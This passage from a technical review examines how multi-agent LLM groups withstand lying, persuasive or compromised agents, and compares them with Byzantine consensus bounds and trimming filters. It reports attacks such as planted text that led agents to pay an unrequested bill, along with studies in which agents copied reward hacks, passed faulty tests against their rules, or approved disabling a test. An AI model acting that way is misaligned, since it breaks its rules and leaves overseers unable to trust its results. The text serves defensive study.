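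The inconsistent liars did the least damage to accuracy. This reverses the classical ranking, in which nodes that tell different nodes different things are the hardest to tolerate. One likely reason is that the orchestrator sees all the final reports together and has less reason to choose a wrong answer when the liars don't agree on one. But the group then depends entirely on the orchestrator. When Liu and colleagues compromised the orchestrator, every previously correct answer became wrong.

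More discussion made little difference. Three colluding liars turned 28% of group answers wrong after one round, 27% after two and 33% after three. Newer models did much better. With GPT-5 in all roles, the figure after one round fell to 6.90%, and with GPT-6 Astra it fell to 3.28%, or two questions out of 61. The Astra figure is within the range for GPT-4o groups that weren't under attack. Liu and colleagues give conversion rates only for GPT-4o, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the honest agents and how much from the orchestrator.

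Liu and colleagues found that false evidence did more harm than lying agents. When they added fabricated documents to the search results of three honest agents, 60% of the group's correct answers became wrong, about twice as many as with three colluding liars. Debate still helped, because a single agent given the same documents lost about 82% of its correct answers.

Debate made the outcome worse in a banking task where the user asked only for a change of address. Planted text led the agents to read an unrelated bill, and two of the five recommended paying it. After one round of discussion, all five recommended paying it, and the orchestrator sent the money. A single agent that read the same two files only changed the address. This is one case, but it suggests that agents that keep their answers to factual questions may still persuade one another to take actions nobody requested.

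### One persuasive agent

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report in *When collaboration fails* that a single persuasive agent lowers a debating group's accuracy by 10–40% and raises agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Larger groups and more rounds of debate didn't reliably help, and neither did simple defences written into the prompt.

The loss of accuracy alone is not evidence of persuasion, since the liar's own vote could cost a group of three about 26 points. The increase in agreement is better evidence because it suggests that honest agents joined the liar. The finding about group size is also better evidence, since the damage should shrink quickly as the group grows if the liar only cast its own vote.

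Amayuelas and colleagues had found almost the same range two years earlier, with losses of 10 to nearly 40 points. They ran groups of three agents, one of them a liar, for three rounds. The first round was each agent's independent answer, and all three agents ran the same model. They also published the honest agents' own accuracy, which lets us leave out the liar's vote:

| Model | Common misconceptions | General knowledge | Medicine | Law |
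|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% → 28% | 62% → 34% | 54% → 31% | 53% → 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% → 34% | 55% → 27% | 43% → 16% | 47% → 28% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 48% → 39% | 65% → 45% | 38% → 24% | 46% → 33% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 55% → 39% | 61% → 53% | 40% → 29% | 53% → 40% |
| GPT-4o | 67% → 65% | 85% → 84% | 76% → 69% | 70% → 75% |

GPT-3.5 agents lost at least 39–49% of their correct answers, depending on the subject, and Llama agents lost at least 63% in medicine. Losses this large would exceed any reasonable fault budget. GPT-4o agents lost at least 9% in medicine and 2% on the questions about misconceptions and general knowledge, but became more accurate on the legal questions despite the liar.

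Extending the debate to as many as nine rounds didn't help on the questions about misconceptions, because agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not return to the correct one. Adding agents raised the group's overall accuracy, but accuracy still fell from round to round by about as much as it did with fewer agents. Warning the honest agents that someone might be trying to mislead them helped some models and not others.

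These results conflict less with Liu and colleagues' than they first appear to. Liu and colleagues measured conversions in GPT-4o, the model that had held up best in 2024, while the 10–40% losses are falls in group accuracy. In both studies, honest agents running GPT-4o usually kept their correct answers. Persuasion also can't explain every large loss, because the weighting rule alone can make a confidence-weighted vote collapse.

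### How much depends on the argument

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o abandoned 51% of its correct answers to difficult multiple-choice questions after three turns of misleading arguments in a one-on-one test. That is about sixteen times the highest rate in Liu and colleagues' debates. The persuader used several techniques, and GPT-4o had no honest agent to support it and no documents to search. The two tests differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

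Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the argument in *Persuasion from Within* by keeping the listeners and questions the same. Three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, debated 400 difficult multiple-choice questions with one liar. The researchers scored only the honest agents.

In the last column below, we apply the losses to our group of ten, which has one liar and can tolerate two converts among its nine honest agents. We assume that agents convert independently and that the rates from these smaller groups also hold for ours.

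| Liar | Honest agents' accuracy | Smallest possible loss of correct answers | Chance that three or more of nine convert at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | – | – |
| Method of Kraidia and colleagues | 56.4% | 18% | 21% |
| Trained persuader from earlier work | 42.8% | 38% | 73% |
| Ju and colleagues' strongest persuader | 25.4% | 63% | 98% |
| Strongest persuader, against agents trained to resist it | 68.8% | 4% | 0.3% |

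The losses are relative to a debate without a liar, not to each agent's first answer. Without a liar, the agents with resistance training scored 71.3%, slightly more than the untrained agents, so the training didn't reduce their accuracy.

The same listeners thus lost between 18% and 63% of their correct answers, depending on who was arguing. A low conversion rate may mean only that the liar was bad at persuasion. Liu and colleagues used ordinary models with hostile instructions as liars, and they acknowledge that better arguments might convert more agents. GPT-6 Astra got its good result against liars of this kind, so we can't tell from it how the model would do against a trained persuader.

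The resistance training is encouraging, particularly because it also worked against the earlier trained persuader, with an accuracy of 68.1%. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new persuader against the hardened agents. An attacker would have good reason to do so, so the 4% is not a worst-case bound.

### The listener and the question

Stronger models seem harder to persuade. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and models that reason before answering were less easily persuaded. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also suggests this, although Amayuelas and colleagues changed the liar's model as well as the listeners'.

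Models also differ in how readily they change their answers, and this has little to do with how often they are right. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, a Grok model revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and often changed the verdict of a Qwen model, yet it was among the least accurate of the three. An operator who chooses agents that rarely change their answers may end up with confident agents that are wrong. Nilayam and colleagues found that mixing model families can make honest agents harder to persuade.

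The question matters because agents rely more on others when they are unsure. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o agents constructed sets of four peer answers to see how much the balance mattered:

| Correct answers among four peers | Agent's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

In Liu and colleagues' test, an honest agent facing three colluding liars has at most one peer on its side, much like the agent in the second row. Yet only 3.26% of the agents that started out correct switched. This may be because they could search documents for the answer, which gave them a reason to disagree with the majority.

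Disagreeing privately isn't enough if agents keep it to themselves. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a simple model of why some studies find that discussion helps and others that it leads to a false consensus. Agents sometimes hide their disagreement, and may then come to hold the answer they have stated. According to the model, discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if agents withhold dissent at a rate below

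γ / (γ + a),

where γ is the net rate at which agents correct their answers and a is the rate at which they adopt an answer they have stated. If γ = 0.2 and a = 0.3, for example, the limit is 40%. Mansuri and colleagues found that telling agents not to withhold dissent increased the benefit of discussion. Turning reasoning off did too, because reasoning raised a and made agents less willing to reconsider a minority's answer. Reasoning may therefore help an agent resist a liar and also make it harder for an honest minority to correct the group.

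An honest agent can also mislead a group. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a test in which three honest agents answered ethical questions. When one agent received a false fact, the group's accuracy fell by 15.8 percentage points. When all three received it, accuracy fell by 32.5 points.

### Conversion by example

Agents can also lead one another astray without arguing, by showing that something works. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass all the tests. They could report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it. Their instructions forbade cheating to make a program pass.

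An agent that cheats here, unlike one that is persuaded, breaks an explicit rule, so it counts toward f even if we define an honest agent as one that follows the rules.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating could also start without a lying agent to set an example. When the instructions mentioned that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work.

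A single accepted example changed most agents' behaviour. The share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% without such an example to 86% with one. It rose from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra and from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this resistance doesn't extend to all Claude models.

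A cheater's recommendation had no measurable effect on how many agents cheated. When a cheater recommended the approach in the team's chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. A warning from an honest agent reduced the number to 18, but it had to come before the system accepted the cheat. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the record didn't show whether it had been accepted.

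Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. A one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the share of agents that cheated from 96% to 68%.

The effect carried over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. This supports the idea that software can undo much of a conversion by removing the text that caused it and starting a new agent.

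Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. No agent's work was marked as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share three rounds later was 12%. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

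The newest models seem to be swayed less by direct pressure than by example. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), frontier models passed at least 93% of tests of whether they would resist a teammate's unsafe requests or report misconduct. Open-weight models resisted the pressure in 75% of tests. Most failures came when a model decided for itself that breaking a rule was harmless. For example, Claude Opus three times approved a colleague's decision to switch off a faulty test, although its instructions forbade changing the tests.

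*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which cheating spread without anyone planting it. A hundred agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on proofs of 71 mathematical conjectures and shared their accepted work in a common library. They solved 37 conjectures honestly in about an hour. Then one agent found a way to get false proofs accepted, others copied it, and within 27 minutes no open problems were left. Although their instructions forbade cheating, 14% of the agents cheated. About a quarter of the agents audited the results, boycotted the work or filed complaints, but Vaid notes that they had no means of stopping the spread.

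The one-third bound allows a group of 100 to tolerate 33 faulty members, so 14 cheating agents were well within the limit. The bound gave no protection because the system accepted each proof without requiring the group to agree on it. With a quorum of 67 votes, a false proof would have needed votes from at least 53 agents that had not cheated.

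## Agreeing on a number: prompted agents and trimming filters

When a debate about a factual question goes wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the honest agents didn't know the answer, gave in to a liar or lost the vote. Two experiments from 2026 avoid this difficulty by asking agents only to agree on an integer between 0 and 50. No integer is correct, and the agents have no reason to prefer one to another. This is close to the task behind the one-third bound, so we can compare the agents' results with what an algorithm could have achieved.

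### Groups without attackers

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer gave this task to groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents running Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round it read the others' latest numbers and shortened versions of their reasons, then sent everyone a new number with a justification. All agents then voted on whether to stop, and the game ended when two thirds voted yes or after 50 rounds. A run counted as valid agreement only if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

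Without attackers, a one-line program could solve this task in a single round by having every agent adopt the lowest number on the list. The agents reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Success also fell with group size, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16.

Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its prompt described all agents as honest, but in 59.1% when the prompt warned that some might be malicious, although none were. With the warning, it also took about twice as long to agree. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to the mention of attackers, but the friendlier prompt also told the agents to trust one another, which may have contributed to the gap.

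De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, offer a possible explanation for the effect of group size. Their agents chose between two equally good options and took turns to update their choice after seeing everyone else's. For nearly all models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the first option's lead as a share of the group, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If the group is split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 2 then joins the larger camp 69% of the time, and one with β = 4 does so 83% of the time.

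Even in a unanimous group, an agent following this formula picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), which is 1.8% for β = 2. If every agent updates once per round, this happens about once every seven rounds in a group of eight and almost once per round in a group of 50. Unanimity among N agents therefore lasts only if β is above roughly (ln N)/2, the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues use. They also found that, for most models, β falls as the group grows. By their estimate, full agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

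### Groups with attackers

Berdoz and colleagues then ran eight honest Qwen3-14B agents with one to four attackers, repeating the test 25 times for each number of attackers. Valid agreement became much rarer. Most failures were timeouts, and the group seldom stopped on an invalid result. The researchers conclude that attackers mainly damage liveness.

The attackers' instructions probably explain much of this pattern. Under these instructions, a timeout counted as a win for the attackers, and they had no particular number to promote. They therefore had little reason to steer the group towards a false value, and the experiment doesn't show whether they could have.

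The stopping rule also made timeouts likely. If attackers never vote to stop, the honest agents have to supply all the votes:

| Attackers, with eight honest agents | All agents | Is n ≥ 3f + 1? | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents that can hold out without causing a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Yes | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | Yes | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | Yes | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | No | 8 | 0 |

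With three or four attackers, a single honest agent that keeps voting to continue causes a timeout, even if all eight honest agents hold the same number. Some of the timeouts may therefore have occurred because agents didn't notice that they had already agreed.

The last row falls outside the one-third bound, since four attackers would require 13 agents. However, the attackers in this experiment had to send everyone the same message. Naqvi, Khan and Vaidya (2018), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus Under Local-Broadcast Model*, note that 2f + 1 nodes are enough in that case, provided every node hears every other. *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) credits Rabin and Ben-Or with proving that this number is both sufficient and necessary. Four attackers then require only nine agents, so an algorithm could have reached agreement in all four combinations. One round would have been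 enough, because all honest agents receive the same list of numbers and could each take its median.

Berdoz and colleagues, though, define success by the correct-proposal condition, which is stricter than the classical definition. No protocol can guarantee this condition when all the agents report different numbers. But the stricter definition accounts for few of the failures, because the agents rarely stopped on an invalid result.

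### How trimming works

Agents that get no instructions on how to reach agreement tend to average. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 agents most often moved to the average of everyone's current numbers. Averaging works well if all agents cooperate, but when some agents were stubborn, they dominated the outcome.

Suppose five honest agents hold 21, 22, 24, 25 and 26, which average 23.6, and two liars report 50 in every round. If each honest agent replaces its number with the average of all seven, the honest agents move to 31.1, then 36.5, and reach 49.1 after ten rounds.

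A trimming filter prevents this by discarding the most extreme numbers before the agent computes its new one. The idea comes from *Reaching approximate agreement in the presence of faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986). In that paper, nodes hold real numbers and need only approximate agreement, which requires the honest nodes' final numbers to be within a chosen distance of one another and within the range of the numbers honest nodes started with.

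In each round, every node collects all n numbers and discards the f lowest and the f highest. Suppose the two liars in the example report 0 and 50, so the full list is 0, 21, 22, 24, 25, 26, 50. With f = 2, a node discards 0 and 21 at one end and 26 and 50 at the other, which leaves 22, 24 and 25. Discarding two honest numbers along with the two lies does no harm, because the remaining numbers are all within the range of the honest numbers.

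Now suppose the liars try to blend in and both report 26. The list becomes 21, 22, 24, 25, 26, 26, 26, and trimming leaves 24, 25 and 26. The liars have raised the average of the remaining numbers from 23.7 to 25, but it is still within the honest agents' range of 21 to 26.

| Liars report | Numbers left after trimming | Their average | Average of all seven numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 50 | 22, 24, 25 | 23.7 | 24.0 |
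| 26 and 26 | 24, 25, 26 | 25.0 | 24.3 |
| 50 and 50 | 24, 25, 26 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| 0 and 0 | 21, 22, 24 | 22.3 | 16.9 |

Trimming doesn't help in the first two rows, where the lies cancel out or are mild. It helps in the last two, where the plain average leaves the honest range. With trimming, two liars who report 50 have no more effect than two who report 26.

A remaining number can't be above the honest range. If one were, the two numbers discarded at the top would be at least as high, so three numbers would be above every honest one, but there are only two liars. The same argument applies at the bottom, and for any f.

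Two liars with private channels can still cause disagreement by each sending 50 to one honest node and 0 to another. Dolev and colleagues limit this disagreement by averaging only the lowest number left after trimming and every f-th number after it. With seven nodes and f = 2, three numbers are left, and each node averages the lowest and highest. One node then averages 24 and 26 to get 25, while the other averages 21 and 24 to get 22.5. Their results are 2.5 apart, half the honest nodes' original spread of 5.

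Dolev and colleagues prove that the spread at least halves in every round if n ≥ 3f + 1, and that no other rule of this general form can guarantee a larger reduction in a single round. In the example, the honest nodes' values are less than 1 apart after three rounds.

The method can fail with one node fewer. Suppose there are six nodes, two of them liars, and two of the honest nodes hold 0 while the other two hold 1. The liars report 0 to the nodes that hold 0, and 1 to those that hold 1. A node that holds 0 then has four zeros and two ones, counting its own. It discards the two highest and two lowest numbers, which leaves only zeros, so it stays at 0. The nodes that hold 1 stay at 1 in the same way, and the liars can prevent agreement forever by repeating these reports.

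Dolev and colleagues also sketch why the method can cope with faults that move between nodes, as long as no more than f nodes are faulty at once. A recovered node collects the current numbers, trims them and continues.

### A filter around a language model

Anand and Pappas tested whether trimming helps their Llama agents, which see one another's latest numbers but no reasons. They used 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B and added a growing number of attackers. With 15 honest agents, the one-third bound allows up to seven attackers. The prompt told honest agents to move towards the bulk of the others' proposals. Some attackers had instructions to push the group towards high numbers and others towards low ones.

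A run succeeded if all honest agents ended with the same number, whatever it was. In the main experiment, with 30 runs per setting, the success rate fell steadily as the number of attackers grew, including in settings where, by the theorem, a working algorithm exists. Anand and Pappas then used ordinary code to remove the f lowest and f highest numbers from each honest agent's list before the agent saw it, with f set to the true number of attackers. The success rate rose to about 100%.

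They repeated the comparison at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are, with ten runs each:

| Temperature | No attackers, no filter | Two attackers, no filter | Two attackers, filter | Four attackers, no filter | Four attackers, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

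The individual figures are rough because there were so few runs. In another test, unfiltered groups with two attackers succeeded in 40% of runs after 10 rounds, 70% after 20 and 20% after 30. With six attackers, they failed every time, regardless of the number of rounds. The filter's advantage is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but even 30 successes in 30 runs are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

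An operator usually doesn't know exactly how many attackers there are, so Anand and Pappas also tested a filter with f = 6 on groups with zero, two or four attackers. Unfiltered groups succeeded in 60%, 30% and 20% of runs respectively, while filtered groups succeeded in every run. Overestimating f did no harm because the honest numbers that remained were close together.

The result without attackers suggests that the filter does more than remove lies. With f = 6, it discards 12 numbers and leaves each agent with two or three from the middle of the list. A small model can probably agree on one of three similar numbers more easily than on one of 15 scattered ones. If so, much of the agreement comes from the code. If the code had also taken the median of the remaining numbers, the group would certainly have agreed and wouldn't have needed the model.

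In the experiment the model still chose the final number, so Dolev and colleagues' proof doesn't apply. The proof requires each node to compute its new number by a fixed rule, but a model given 22, 24 and 25 may answer 40. A program could force the answer into the range of the remaining numbers, which would guarantee a result in the honest range. It would not guarantee agreement, because some agents might always choose the lowest permitted number and others the highest, so the program would have to choose the number to guarantee both.

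The filter kept working with more than seven attackers. Anand and Pappas explain that the bound means only that some adversary could defeat the group, not that every adversary will. Their attackers sent extreme numbers, which trimming removes. Each attacker also sent the same number to every agent, so the weaker requirement of 2f + 1 agents applied, which 15 honest agents meet with up to 14 attackers.

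Anand and Pappas warn that attackers who stay inside the honest range could evade the filter. The worked example shows that such attackers still couldn't move a fixed averaging rule outside that range. No one has tested whether they could keep language models that use the filter from agreeing.

The results were less clear in a network where agents could hear only some of the others. Trimming with a fixed averaging rule works there only if the network is well enough connected. After removing any f nodes and picking any two separate groups from the rest, at least one group must have a member that hears from f + 1 of the remaining nodes outside its group. Otherwise, both groups could discard every value they hear from outside and never change their own.

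Anand and Pappas's network met this condition for up to four attackers. Unfiltered agents already did well there, and the filter added little. They suggest that the dense connections made the group robust. But unfiltered agents did badly in a fully connected network, which is even denser. Perhaps a small model does better with a shorter list of numbers, which would also fit the filter's success when there were no attackers.

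### Stronger models and competing preferences

Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.2 3B are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so we can't infer from their failure rates how often current models would fail. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to settle conflicts over who should take which goal. Five of the seven models agreed in the first round on more than 90% of conflicts, but the two Llama models agreed on only 71% and 61%. Llama agents may therefore be an unusually poor test of whether language models can agree.

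Neither number game gave the agents any preference about the outcome. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) gave 36 agents a choice between red and blue. Half preferred red and half preferred blue. If all 36 chose the same colour, those who preferred it earned £0.20 and the others earned £0.15. Otherwise, nobody earned anything. Agents saw only their neighbours' choices, and in some games they could also exchange messages.

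ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached full agreement in 129 of 180 games. Six older open models reached it in 2 of 1,080 games under the same conditions. Across all conditions, including some in which agents could message the whole network, the older models reached it in 165 of 2,160 games. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters succeeded in 59 games and the version with 72 billion succeeded in 3.

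Network structure still mattered for the stronger model. When the ChatGPT agents formed nine tight groups of four with few links between them, they never reached agreement without messages, but they did in 18 of 30 games with messages. In such a network, each agent can follow its local majority while the whole group remains divided.

Jones and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's success to a strong tendency to follow the majority and a low tendency to hold out against it. A liar could exploit both traits. Their game had no attackers, so it doesn't show how well ChatGPT would do if some agents lied. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about De Marzo and colleagues' work, mentions a follow-up study in which groups of agents unanimously made wrong decisions.

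Results from stronger models therefore weaken the evidence that agents can't agree. But the theorem still shows only that a good algorithm exists, and a prompted model may not carry it out.

### When the right number is outside the range

A trimming filter keeps the result within the range of the honest agents' starting numbers. This is useful protection if the agents are averaging measurements of the same thing, but a handicap if each agent knows something the others don't.

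Suppose a shop normally needs 10 workers. Four agents each know of a different order that will require two more, so each starts with an estimate of 12. The right number is 18, but because every agent starts at 12, approximate agreement requires the group to choose 12. The agents can reach 18 only by telling each other about the orders.

In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) ran a more complicated version of this task. Four agents estimated how many workers a business needed in each of three roles, and each agent had one private fact. For some roles, all the facts pointed in the same direction, so the right number lay outside the range of first estimates. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models, and none were attackers. The group's answer for each role was the median of the agents' final numbers.

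When agents sent explanations along with their numbers, the group's answer was within one worker of the right one for every role in 221 of 240 runs, compared with 8 of 240 when they sent only numbers. Explanations also helped them agree. The agents' final numbers were within one worker of each other in 223 runs with explanations and 21 without, although nobody had told the agents to agree.

Agreement was harder when the facts overlapped. In a second task, two of the six agents' facts described the same contract in different units, and another fact was that a contract one of the agents knew about had been cancelled. With explanations, the group's answer was accurate in 164 of 240 runs, but the agents agreed to within one worker in only 100 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents were both accurate and in agreement in all 40 of their runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents achieved both in only 5 of 40.

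*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) shows that standard models of opinion dynamics, in which each agent repeatedly moves towards the average of its neighbours, have the same limitation as trimming. No agent in such a model can leave the range of the initial opinions, so these models can't describe a discussion in which agents combine what they know.

One way around the problem is to let the agents discuss freely and trim only their final numbers. Gao does this by taking the median, which is what remains after trimming as much as possible from both ends. As long as liars are a minority, the median lies within the range of the honest agents' final numbers. But the liars can influence those numbers during the discussion. In the shop example, a liar that reports 50 workers at the end has little effect on the median. If it invents an order that needs six more workers, and the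 honest agents believe it, they all change their numbers from 18 to 24, and the median also becomes 24.

Trimming therefore protects a group from false numbers but not from false arguments. Anand and Pappas's agents were safe from persuasive arguments because they couldn't send any. An operator who lets agents exchange arguments so that they can learn from one another loses that protection.

### Why arguments are harder to trim than numbers

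A filter can't trim extreme arguments as it trims extreme numbers, because arguments can't be ordered from lowest to highest. The nearest equivalent is to turn each argument into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors.

Vaidya and Garg (2013) showed in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* that trimming each number separately isn't enough for agreement on vectors. In a version of their example, three honest agents assign probabilities to three possible answers. The first holds (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), the second (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and the third (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). A liar reports (0, 0, 0). For each answer, trimming removes the 2/3 and the 0, leaving two values of 1/6. The result, (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), adds up to one half, so it isn't a valid set of probabilities.

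Vaidya and Garg therefore require the result to be a weighted average of the honest agents' whole vectors. For vectors of d numbers in a synchronous network, this takes

n ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1)

nodes. For a single number this is the familiar 3f + 1. If a program represents each argument by 300 numbers, a group would need 302 agents to tolerate one liar.

Even a group that large might gain little, because honest arguments vary so much. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, converted agents' written reasons into vectors and measured the angle between each one and the centre of the honest group. One in ten honest texts was more than 0.99 radians from the centre. Their filter accepted only texts within 0.65 radians, so it already excluded some honest ones.

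Xu and Ounis then wrote attacks that kept the honest agents' verdict but corrupted the reasons for it. Of the attacks designed to evade the filter, 90% fell within the accepted distance. They conclude that a guarantee of staying in the honest range is "close to vacuous" for such texts, because a liar can easily write something false that falls within that range.

When Xu and Ounis made the agents answer in a stricter format, the honest answers became about twenty times less spread out. The attacks then differed from the honest answers more than the honest answers differed from one another, which made filtering possible. Trimming seems to work better the more closely an answer resembles a number, but a strict format also leaves less room for the explanations that Gao's agents needed.

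Lee and colleagues adapt trimming to written answers in another way. Each agent judges how far to trust the messages it receives and filters them accordingly. This doesn't require arguments to have a numerical order, but a liar may be able to persuade the model that does the filtering.

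## Weighting messages by confidence

A group can also filter written answers by scoring each one, most simply by the agent's own confidence. If agents tend to be more confident when they are right, the group could follow its most confident members, and one competent agent might outweigh several poor ones.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a protocol on this idea in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They report that it works with six malicious agents out of seven, while the one-third bound allows only two.

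### How CP-WBFT works

The protocol, CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance), needs a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every answer. Zheng and colleagues obtain these scores in two ways.

One way to get an agent's confidence is to ask for it. The prompt tells each agent to give a number after its answer and explains the scale. On mathematics problems, a number below 0.2 means the agent is very uncertain, and one above 0.8 means it is completely sure of its method and calculations.

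The other way is to estimate confidence from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each piece of the text. A program averages one layer's hidden states over the whole answer and compresses the result from about 4,096 numbers to 256. A simple classifier then turns these into a probability that the answer is right. Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier on answers they already knew to be right or wrong. On new problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, it judged 84–85% of answers correctly.

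The protocol then takes two steps:

1. Each agent compares its confidence with that of its neighbours, the agents it can hear from. If a neighbour is more confident, the agent adopts that neighbour's answer.
2. The protocol groups the agents by answer and calculates the mean confidence of each group. The answer with the highest mean wins. The number of supporters matters only if two means are equal.

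Unlike a majority vote, the second step can choose an answer that only one agent supports over one that several support. If four agents support one answer with a mean confidence of 0.80, and a single agent whose messages they can't receive supports another at 0.85, the single agent's answer wins. One agent can therefore act as a quorum if its confidence is high enough.

### What the malicious agents were told

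Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents. One agent ran a stronger model, and the other six, which they called malicious, ran a weaker one. For each test they selected ten questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one tended to get wrong. The questions came from GSM8K and XSTest, which checks whether a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to choke an opponent in judo.

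None of the agents' instructions printed in the appendix mention lying. The prompt for mathematics problems begins, "You are a helpful assistant. Please solve the math problem step by step". Zheng and colleagues list no separate prompt for malicious agents. Their section on attack strategies covers only where the weaker agents are placed in the network, and in the confidence prompt they ask every agent for an honest assessment. Any errors the agents made were therefore epistemic faults, and by the usual definition all seven agents were honest.

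When Zheng and colleagues tested self-reported confidence on mathematics problems in a fully connected group of seven agents, 70% of the agents' first answers were correct. Even if the stronger agent got every question right, the weaker, "malicious" agents must have been right about 65% of the time. On average, about five of the seven agents started with the correct answer, so a plain majority vote would probably have done well too.

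The test with hidden states was harder. Exactly one seventh of the first answers were correct, which fits a stronger agent that was always right and six weaker ones that were always wrong, yet the group chose the right answer every time. This is a success for the classifier, but its task was easier than finding one good answer among seven. The six weaker agents were copies of one model with little or no randomness in their replies, so they probably gave nearly identical answers, and the classifier only had to choose between two.

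The classifier was also trained on marked answers, which gave it information that a vote doesn't contain and makes it an imperfect version of the outside verifier that He and Yu's proof requires. It needs an operator who runs all the models and can read their hidden states, because an agent on an attacker's computer could send any hidden states.

The table shows the results for five of the seven network shapes that Zheng and colleagues tried. In a star, all messages pass through one central agent.

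| Network | Hidden states: agents right at the end | Self-reported, mathematics: agents right before and after | Self-reported, XSTest: agents right before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7 of 7 | 70% → 90% | 26% → 30% |
| Star, stronger agent at the centre | 7 of 7 | 61% → 100% | 21% → 43% |
| Tree | 4 of 7 | 59% → 73% | 20% → 9% |
| Chain | 3 of 7 | 70% → 81% | 31% → 31% |
| Star, weaker agent at the centre | 2 of 7 | 67% → 69% | 17% → 4% |

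With hidden states, the pattern is what we would expect if only the stronger agent's direct neighbours copied it. In the last row, five of the seven agents ended with a wrong answer. The group's answer was still right on all ten questions, because the second step follows the highest mean confidence.

Self-reported confidence did much worse on XSTest, where accuracy fell in three of the seven networks although no agent was lying. The prompt defines confidence as how sure the agent is that it should answer the question. All ten questions were harmless, which favoured the method, because an agent that wrongly refused was supposed to report a low number and lose influence. On a dangerous request, the same scale would give a correct refusal almost no weight.

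Ten questions are also too few to support a strong claim about reliability. Even if they had been a random sample, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a failure rate of about 25%.

### Why the one-third bound survives

As with Anand and Pappas's attackers, the bound means only that some faulty nodes could defeat the group, so six well-meaning agents that don't defeat it are not a counterexample.

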